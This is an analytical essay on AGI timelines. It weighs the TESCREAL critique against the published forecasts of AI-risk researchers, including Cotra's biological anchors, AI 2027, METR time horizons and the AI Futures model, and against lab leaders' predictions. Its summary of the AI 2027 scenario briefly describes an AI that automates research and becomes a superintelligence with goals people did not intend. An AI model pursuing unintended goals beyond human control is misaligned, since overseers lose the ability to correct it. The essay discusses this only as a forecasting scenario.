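The shared institutions are easier to document than the shared ideas. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and the investor Peter Thiel gave it more than $1.6 million. In 2010 Demis Hassabis approached Thiel after the Singularity Summit and secured his investment in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn were also early backers of DeepMind. Tallinn helped to found the Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, as Torres notes in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and others, had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to the editors of the first book on the subject.

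A small network paid for both the best-known group of pessimists about AI and one of the first companies to aim for AGI. Its members evidently thought AGI was possible and would matter enormously, at a time when most researchers avoided the subject. Their investments are weaker evidence of when they expected it. An investor can sensibly back a project that has a 5% chance of succeeding in 30 years, and a founder with an unfashionable goal has to seek out sympathetic investors. The investments are even weaker evidence of a belief in scaling, because DeepMind began a decade before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling curves.

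OpenAI has a similar history. In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to it, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the effective altruism movement, gave it $30 million. The grant was a small part of OpenAI's funding but large for a philanthropist. At the least, people who worried about AI thought AGI plausible enough to justify spending $30 million.

Anthropic is the better case for the critics. Its founders were confident in scaling but feared the results, and Globaia reports that the company raised $704 million within a year, mostly from people whom Gebru and Torres associate with the bundle. Anyone who financed the company was paying for larger models. But $500 million, about 71%, came from the businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His investment is evidence of what one very rich effective altruist was willing to bet on,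 but it isn't enough to establish what his movement believed.

Some of the links are weak. Globaia lists a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

Nearly all this evidence connects AI-risk advocates with frontier lab leaders. It has little to do with effective accelerationism, which began in 2022, after DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded. Marc Andreessen, its richest supporter, described himself as a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, but his critics coined the word, so he may have been teasing them. Torres also grants that Microsoft and Google want AGI for profit, and says that ideology is the other part of the story. Shareholders can want AGI for profit without holding any of the seven ideologies.

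### What the critics say about dates

Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, makes the claim about timing most plainly. In a passage that *Effective obfuscation* quotes, she writes that effective altruism and effective accelerationism both assume a super-powerful AGI is "just around the corner". Her main concern is that this assumption crowds out discussion of the harm AI already does. In the passage, she doesn't name anyone in either camp who gave a date.

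Other critics attribute the belief to different people. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, attributes it to chief executives, who promise AGI "any day now". Torres's essay on e/acc says that, "according to many longtermists", we are on the cusp of building AGI, and then describes the critical period as the next few years or perhaps the next few decades. It doesn't say when any accelerationist expects AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* accuses companies of using ChatGPT as proof that further leaps are close. In these passages, the people who expect AGI soon are executives and many longtermists. Only White's general statement covers accelerationists.

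In the same essay, Torres gives a reason for longtermists' alarm that does not depend on AGI being near. Longtermists believe that everyone will die if researchers learn to build AGI before they learn to control it, and that the result will be a utopia if they learn to control it first. Because the danger comes from building AGI first, someone who expected AGI in 2060 and a solution to the control problem in 2080 would have the same reason to demand a slowdown as someone who expected them in 2030 and 2050, though less reason to hurry. The accelerationist argument does not depend on a near date either. Andreessen says that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI could have prevented, and a year's delay would cause those deaths whether AGI was five years away or forty.

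Torres does give timing a role at one point, writing in the Truthdig essay on the acronym that people in the movement first hoped for AGI and that, as it got closer, some began to worry it would turn on its creators. This may be true of people who took up the subject after ChatGPT, but it doesn't fit Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book called doom the "default outcome" of a badly designed AGI and expected human-level machines by about mid-century.

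The First Monday paper discusses the drawbacks of scaling more than whether it will lead to AGI. By Jaiswal's account, Gebru and Torres object that models advertised as stepping stones to AGI consume enormous resources, and that developers rarely document or even understand the huge datasets behind them. A person can accept or reject these objections regardless of whether they believe larger models will lead to AGI.

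Gebru and Torres also point to incompatible definitions of AGI, which count against a shared date for its arrival. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, wanted a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. A company could build the first without coming close to the second. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can test such a loosely specified system for safety.

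Later versions of the critique are still mostly about origins and visions of the future. Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) relies on Torres for its account of what technology magnates believe and what future they want to create. In the reference entry *TESCREAL*, Torres asks who founded the leading AI companies and why, and answers that the AI race emerged from this movement.

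### Brennan's reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the argument. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but Brennan thinks their disagreement rests on shared assumptions: that human minds are not special, that the future will get very strange very quickly, that AI is one of the most important technologies, and that our descendants can and should settle the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would be struck by how much the two parties agree on, such as support for elections and the right to criticise rulers, and would need the concept of liberal democracy to understand their disagreements.

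The comparison works well, and it also shows that shared beliefs imply little about dates. Knowing that both parties believe in elections doesn't help anyone guess what either expects inflation to be next year. Of Brennan's four assumptions, only the one about speed relates to timing, and it is about how fast things will change, not when the change will start. None of the four is about scaling.

Brennan mainly objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Gebru and Torres do say that not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to these ideologies. But that caveat covers people who hold none of the seven views, while Brennan is asking about people who may hold one and reject the other six.

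Torres's essay on the TESCREAL acronym first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". A person who gives to an effective altruist charity and reads LessWrong meets the second definition without holding any particular belief about AGI. That definition is so broad that it is easy to find many TESCREALists in both camps, but finding them gives little evidence of what they believe.

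Brennan's account of timing supports the critics' claim better than their own arguments do. People who worry about advanced AI, Brennan writes, generally expect it "very soon", and their models generally predict it long before 2100. Few people reorganise their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of AI in the next two centuries. This corrects Zuckerman, whose account makes the worry sound like a bet on remote possibilities. But Brennan's description is still loose, since 2060 is long before 2100 but hardly very soon. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 is also less likely to spend a career on it today, so AI-risk advocates would tend to expect it soon even if nobody had taught them to.

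### Inheriting a belief about AGI

Brennan ends by saying that Torres's critique does not help anyone work out how likely advanced AI is in the next century. This is slightly unfair. The history can't settle whether AGI is near, but it could explain why people think it is. If they would have thought so regardless of the evidence, we should trust them less.

An idea's origin is not enough to discredit it. Richard Price, the clergyman who published Bayes' theorem in the 18th century, valued it partly because he thought it helped prove the existence of God. Forecasters now use the theorem without sharing his conclusion. To discredit a forecast by its origin, a critic would have to show that the forecaster took the AGI date from the movement and keeps it when the evidence changes.

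The belief in scaling plausibly descends from earlier forecasts. In 2005, long before anyone had fitted a scaling law to a language model, Kurzweil was predicting machine intelligence from the growth of computing power. The habit of using an exponential curve to predict a date is therefore older than the evidence people now cite for it. But not everyone who encountered the idea early believed it. Gwern doubted it for years, until the curves for language models persuaded him, though he is only one person and an unusually well-documented one.

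Studying what the camps say now is a better way to find out what they believe. Lorimer and Menzat studied the public statements of influential technology commentators and found that the commentators wrongly treat human and artificial intelligence as equivalent. If so, the commentators share a mistake about what AGI is, but they could still disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

Hassabis shows that someone can keep the old vocabulary while having newer reasons for expecting AGI soon. In May 2026, sixteen years after he met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, he told Google's developer conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". That quotation strongly supports Gebru and Torres' claim. But when he said that AGI could be four years away or less, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributed the forecast to his growing confidence in the industry's technical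 approach. If that approach stalls, he will have a reason to change his date, which he would not have if he had simply adopted it at the summit.

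## Dates from AI-risk forecasters, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, a major forecast from the AI-risk community predicted transformative AI around 2050. By April 2026, two of the community's best-known forecasters expected AI to take over the coding work of an AGI company, one in about 2028 and the other in about 2030. Part of the gap exists because AI would probably automate coding before it transformed the world, and the rest exists because forecasters changed their minds. The forecasters published their methods, so outsiders can check how much of the change came from scaling.

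### Cotra's biological anchors

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. When she posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020, she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the graphs on social media.

Cotra asked in which year a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she split this into two questions, how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020 and when anyone could pay for that many.

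Nobody knew the answer to the first question. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, made six guesses about how much computing had gone into "training" it, and gave each guess a weight.

| Guess | What it counts | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
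| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network that waits up to about 32 years for feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the activity of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six guesses were far too low. For comparison, training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations.

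The "horizon" in three of these guesses is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The effect is clear almost at once when a model predicts the next word, but it might take months to show when a model runs a company, so each lesson requires far more computing power. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

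For the second question, she extended three trends. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computing power needed. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Together, these trends would increase the effective computing power of the largest run about 2.5-fold a year.

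Cotra's model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She chose a round number, 2050, as her median to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is a clearer example than Kurzweil's of accepting scaling without expecting AGI soon. She assumed that a large enough training run would work, but her median was still 30 years away. Because one of the main funders of AI-risk work commissioned the forecast, it also counts against the claim that people worried about AI in 2020 thought AGI was imminent.

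### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Cotra's whole approach was misguided. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he compared Cotra's report to a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, and that supercomputers would match it, and produce strong AI, by about 2010. He was nearly right about the hardware, which reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

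Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no graph of the second and know almost nothing about the third. Not knowing any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast. In his view, the brain's computing power doesn't show how much AGI needs, because an AI will use computing power in a completely different way. He noted that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that figure to predict AGI for the year when a computer can draw 20 watts.

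Cotra's model did allow for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought it treated them too much as a reduction in the computing power needed. If algorithms halve that requirement every two to three years, researchers using 2006 methods and about 50 times the computing power should have been able to match the AI of 2021. He found this absurd because researchers in 2006 were only starting to learn how to train networks with several layers, and some old methods can't reach the goal with any feasible amount of computing power.

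He also noticed that Cotra's median was exactly 30 years away, which fits a generalisation he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. The joke doesn't identify a mistake in the model.

Yudkowsky thought that "timing this stuff is just plain hard". Nuclear weapons and powered flight both surprised people who had thought about them two years earlier. He had also learned this from experience. In 1999, as a teenager, he had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself past human level. Astral Codex Ten's review of the dispute noted that Yudkowsky gives few numbers, though he did bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether the world would end by 2030.

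Yudkowsky, the best-known AI-risk advocate, nonetheless expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, partly because he had less faith in scaling. He argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find a better method first.

### What went wrong with the 2050 median

In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more confidence that models could learn from short tasks, and surprisingly fast progress in AI.

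In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra did not change her estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, which turned out to be the number that mattered most. A reader asked in the comments whether she still believed it, since newer data suggested that efficiency doubled every year. Readers also pointed out that her estimate of how much data a model needs was too low because it predated Chinchilla. One compared her estimate of 22 trillion data points for a typical transformative model with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text. Correcting the data estimate moved the forecast date later, while correcting the efficiency estimate moved it much earlier.

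Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that Cotra had been roughly right about spending and the price of computing, when few people foresaw the boom in data centres. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%.

Cotra had taken the figure mainly from one paper on the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. That requirement had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it was a broader and vaguer goal. But researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on AlexNet's task, while far more remained at the frontier. She had written that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model.

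Alexander writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year. Alexander estimates that AGI needs about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would take nearly 22 years to provide that, until around 2042, which is close to the 2043 that Davidson's model gave. At 10.7-fold, it would take under 12 years, until around 2032. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with measured growth rates, he got 2030.

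Alexander concludes that the choice of biological guess hardly mattered, and the high and low guesses do roughly cancel out. But the long-horizon guess requires 100,000 times as much computing power as the short-horizon one, a difference of nine years at 3.6-fold annual growth. The average worked well partly because Cotra spread her weights evenly around a sensible middle, which Alexander admits may have been luck.

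Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit. In his view, the new paradigm hasn't arrived, and progress has been smooth enough to measure. But Yudkowsky had said that AGI would come before the 2050s either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and the first now looks likely. Alexander treats the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a kink in the trend. Someone who considers reinforcement learning on long chains of thought a new paradigm could judge the argument differently.

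Cotra's model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider typical. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. A range of values would have made early dates more likely.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less comfortable explanation, that social pressure had more or less fixed the conclusion in advance and Cotra would have adjusted some other number if she had got algorithmic progress right. The commenter cited her own statement that the 2022 changes came mostly from thinking and talking to people "rather than updates from events in the world". Alexander replied that Cotra had used the only suitable study, and that even adjusting its figure in the other direction would have left the date far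 too late. The commenter answered that her 2022 post listed about five other changes that shortened the timeline, so she'd had plenty of room to reach an earlier date in 2020.

Neither side can prove its case. But if social pressure affected the 2020 forecast, it made the date later, because a very near date would have sounded absurd to most people at the time. A movement that taught its members to believe AGI was imminent would presumably have made the date earlier.

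### Kokotajlo and AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo instead wrote a year-by-year story about the future of AI, *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in 2021. The writer of a story has to commit to details that a probability distribution can leave out, and readers can compare the story with events as they happen.

He later founded the AI Futures Project, and in April 2025 he, Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published a second scenario, *AI 2027*. In it, AI agents do most of the research at a fictional company called OpenBrain by the middle of 2027, and progress on algorithms is ten times faster than it would be without them. The company then creates a superhuman AI researcher. By the end of the year there is a superintelligence whose goals are not the ones people intended.

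Scaling is only the first part of this argument. Larger training runs and better algorithms produce an AI that can do research, and the AI then speeds up research. The near date for superintelligence depends on that feedback loop, which no scaling law describes. Someone could accept the forecast for automated coding but reject everything after it, for instance because experiments need chips, which take time to make.

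The pace of *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, Lifland told AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but the team had not agreed on 2027 as its prediction. Lifland's own median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030, later than the December 2028 given by the team's model, because he allowed for possible mistakes in the model. He now thinks he was right to do so.

In December 2025 the team published a new model, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It has three stages, in which AI automates coding, then automates "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and then an intelligence explosion occurs. The first milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone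 was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

Lifland's new date was therefore about two years later, even though an automated coder is slightly less capable than the superhuman coder he had forecast in April. The later dates came with a rebuilt model, so they reflected a change of method at least as much as any news about AI.

### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

The new model kept Cotra's basic structure, estimating how much effective compute a milestone would need and when developers would have it. But it based the estimate of required compute on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rather than on the brain.

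METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results to find its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Some forecasters prefer the 80% time horizon, which is shorter because it requires the model to be more reliable.

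METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that AI models' time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Forecasters have to decide which of these trends will continue.

Suppose an AI needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, to replace a software engineer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would require 167-fold growth, or about 7.4 doublings. That would take about 30 months at four months per doubling, ending in mid-2028, or about 52 months at seven months per doubling, ending in mid-2030.

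The table repeats the calculation for two other targets.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 12 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 9.0 | early 2029 | spring 2031 |

Every date in the table assumes that some finite horizon is enough. If so, even a large mistake about the target moves the date by only a year or two, because the horizon grows exponentially. But the assumption may be wrong. An engineer's third year at a company is different from three separate one-year projects, because the engineer remembers the first two years.

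The calculation also starts almost at the limit of what METR can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The twelve-hour starting point is less than half a doubling below that limit, so METR cannot yet check whether the trend holds for about seven of the 7.4 doublings. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A correction of that size adds only about six weeks to the forecast based on a four-month doubling time, so the difficulty of measuring long tasks is the more serious problem. A model also fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and few employers would accept that failure rate on year-long projects.

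### Why the dates moved in April 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier. They define AGI as AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The main reason was that the team switched to METR's newer measurements, which showed a faster trend, and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from five and a half months, Kokotajlo to four months and Lifland to four and a half.

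Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. On a simple exponential trend, that removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. The faster doubling time would probably have a larger effect, since it saves 15 months for every ten doublings that remain. Opus 4.6 brought his date forward both as a data point on the trend and as his reason for lowering the required horizon.

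The team also cited the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached more than $2.5 billion a year on an annualised basis nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies also kept telling the team that automated AI research was coming, and some expected it sooner than the team did. The team gave these claims only a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies believed in a near date, that would be strong evidence against one.

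That argument is reasonable, but it means the forecasts of risk advocates and lab employees are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

Small differences in judgement still had large effects. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more carefully and found they were close to Lifland's on both milestones. The forecaster admitted that these views "aren't that stable on reflection".

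### Three methods in August 2026

By August the team was dissatisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend would speed up, which could change the predicted date enormously.

They added two methods. The one they trust most uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AGI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In the simple version of the model, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

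Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months, ending in spring 2028.

The estimate of present uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its own employees in April 2026, their average answer was 4. The same calculation gives autumn 2027 with an uplift of 4 and spring 2030 with 1.04. The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys implied about two months, which the team raised to three and a half because the company's newest model was ahead of its usual trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt had revised his own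 dates after GPT-5.

The other new method uses revenue. Annualised revenue at the leading AI developer has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The team extended this relationship and guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is useful because customers are paying for real work, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. The team expects annual revenue growth to slow from tenfold to between fivefold and sevenfold.

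The resulting dates were slightly earlier than in April. All three methods gave nearly the same answer, which made Kokotajlo more confident, and his grading of AI 2027 against events pointed to similar dates. He had chosen his parameters without calculating the results first. But he chose all of them himself, and all three methods feed into the same model of AI progress and extend recent exponential growth. If something such as a chip shortage slowed growth in horizons, uplift and revenue together, all three methods could fail at once. The team acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

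Lifland again added time for unknown mistakes and for a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. It gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he reduced to 60% and 80%.

The team also clarified that their dates now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. A risk advocate who campaigns for a pause can therefore have a median of 2028 under this assumption and still expect the actual date to be later if he thinks the campaign might succeed.

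### Risk advocates who doubt the dates or the method

Kokotajlo's dates are early even among people who worry about AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. The post acknowledges comments from Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, so the disagreement was among people who read one another's drafts. It also concerned a very near date, and someone could share Redwood's doubts about early 2027 and still expect powerful AI by 2032.

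Steven Byrnes doubts that language models will scale to superintelligence, and his objection about continual learning applies to larger models as much as to current ones. If he is right, the trends in METR's data could continue for years, and language models could automate a lot of programming, without leading to the kind of AI he fears most. His view removes the main reason for confidence in an early date but doesn't rule one out, because an automated coder might still help researchers find the missing method.

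Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who published *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* in 2023, expects AGI later than Kokotajlo and Lifland do. His views are evidence against the claim that people worry about extinction because they believe AGI is imminent.

Yudkowsky, Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen are a small group, and their views don't show what most risk advocates believe. But journalists most often choose Yudkowsky to represent the "doomers", and his case for alarm has never depended on a date. If language models stopped improving, he could still make the same argument about whatever kind of AI came next, whereas Kokotajlo would have to rewrite his forecast.

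## Dates from frontier lab leaders, 2020 to 2026

Cotra and Kokotajlo published their forecasting models, so anyone can change a number and see how the forecast date changes. The people who run the leading AI companies usually give a date in an interview or a blog post, with a sentence or two of explanation. They have seen unreleased AI systems that outside forecasters haven't, which is a good reason to listen to them, but they are also speaking to investors, recruits and regulators. Their dates are hard to compare because they often mean different things by AGI.

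### What the labs mean by AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg popularised it in the early 2000s with Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI then wrote its own definition into its charter. It also agreed on another with Microsoft, according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence*.

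| Whose definition | What has to exist |
|---|---|
| Legg, Goertzel and Voss | A system that can learn to do reliably any cognitive task that a competent person can |
| OpenAI's charter | A highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits |
| Demis Hassabis | A system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have |
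| Dario Amodei ("powerful AI") | A model at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields |

A system could meet the charter's definition and still fail at things Hassabis requires, because the charter's definition covers only most work. Under the agreement with Microsoft, a product qualifies by being very profitable, even if it is narrow, so a highly capable general system sold at a loss would not qualify.

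Declaring AGI would also have financial consequences. Goldman reports that under a contract clause, Microsoft would lose some access to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared AGI, and that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, was pushing to remove the clause.

### Altman on superintelligence

Sam Altman has given dates for superintelligence as well as for AGI, and the superintelligence dates have been steadier.

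In 2023 OpenAI called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations, according to *Openai Ceo Sam Altman Says Superintelligence Is A Few Thousand Days Away*. In September 2024 Altman wrote on his blog that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). He said it might take longer but was confident it would be achieved. Two to four thousand days from that post is early 2030 to autumn 2035.

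A year later, according to Fortune (2025), he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models doing things that people cannot do. That is a weak forecast, since programs that predict protein structures could already do something people can't. He was bolder in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), posted that December, where he called the company "almost certain" to build superintelligence within another ten years.

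Altman's date barely moved in two and a half years. He first gave 2033, then the early 2030s, and finally 2035. Over that period, he went from considering the outcome conceivable to considering it almost certain.

Sam Altman's reason for his 2024 prediction was close to the scaling hypothesis. The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* reports that he credited deep learning, which had worked and improved predictably with scale.

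### Altman on AGI

Altman's statements about AGI are much harder to put in order. In late 2024 he told Garry Tan of Y Combinator that "we basically know what to go do" to reach it, partly by using current models in creative ways. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who collects such forecasts, also records Altman's view that current hardware would be enough for AGI. Goldman adds that Altman thought AGI might come in 2025.

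At about the same time, Altman told The New York Times' DealBook Summit that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "will matter much less". The journalist Alex Heath took this as an attempt to lower expectations. Altman said that the world would mostly go on as before when AGI arrived, and that many of the safety worries applied to the long period between AGI and superintelligence. OpenAI had once said that AGI could "elevate humanity", and expecting less of AGI makes it easier to predict that it will arrive soon.

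Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* in January that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The statement gives no date, though people often quote it as a prediction that AGI was imminent. The post's dated forecast is about AI agents, which he thought "may" join the workforce in 2025 and noticeably change what companies produce. He didn't describe how OpenAI would build AGI.

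By August 2025 Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Goldman connects the change to GPT-5, which had just disappointed many people who expected a breakthrough. Max Tegmark gave her a harsher explanation, that Altman wanted to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models. Both explanations may be partly right, but Altman had doubted the label even when he was most confident. In a January 2025 interview reported in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said that each of OpenAI's five levels of AI, which run from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an organisation, would count as "AGI" to some people. He hoped the levels would give people something more specific to discuss than whether a system was AGI.

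Sam Altman soon went back to using the term AGI. According to Windows Central, he suggested on Big Technology's podcast that AGI might already have gone by unnoticed because "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter does define it. In early 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then said a few days later that he had meant this spiritually rather than literally, as The Verge noted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

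Altman gave his most definite date in August 2026. Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, reported that Altman thought OpenAI was "not quite yet" there but expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the company was "80% of the way". Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out that nobody has a scale for measuring that 80%.

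This time Altman gave a specific reason for his forecast. He expected the coming Astra models to be OpenAI's first that could make important inventions, an ability he considers close to AGI. In a demonstration for TIME, 16 AI agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem, worked on the parts and assembled a possible proof. But outsiders can hardly check his forecast, because OpenAI may never release the system and Altman decides whether to call it AGI.

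### Amodei's nearly constant date

Amodei dislikes the term AGI. Since 2023 he has kept to nearly the same years while describing a much more capable machine.

In August 2023 Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years, so by 2025 or 2026, a model might seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote instead about "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explains as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. He expects running a model to take millions of times less computing power than training it, so the data centre that trained it could run a huge number of copies.

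A Nobel laureate knows far more than a generally well-educated person, so keeping the date almost fixed made the forecast much bolder.

Amodei was most specific in January 2025, in an essay on export controls that Lockwood quotes. He wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. "Most likely" is a stronger claim than "as early as". His estimate of the chips and money required also suggests that he thought scale was the main thing missing.

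A year later at Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist asked him if he still stood by those years. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he didn't expect them to be "that far off". He said that models good at coding and AI research help build the next generation, which is better at both and speeds up the one after that. Some of Anthropic's engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. Amodei guessed that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish.

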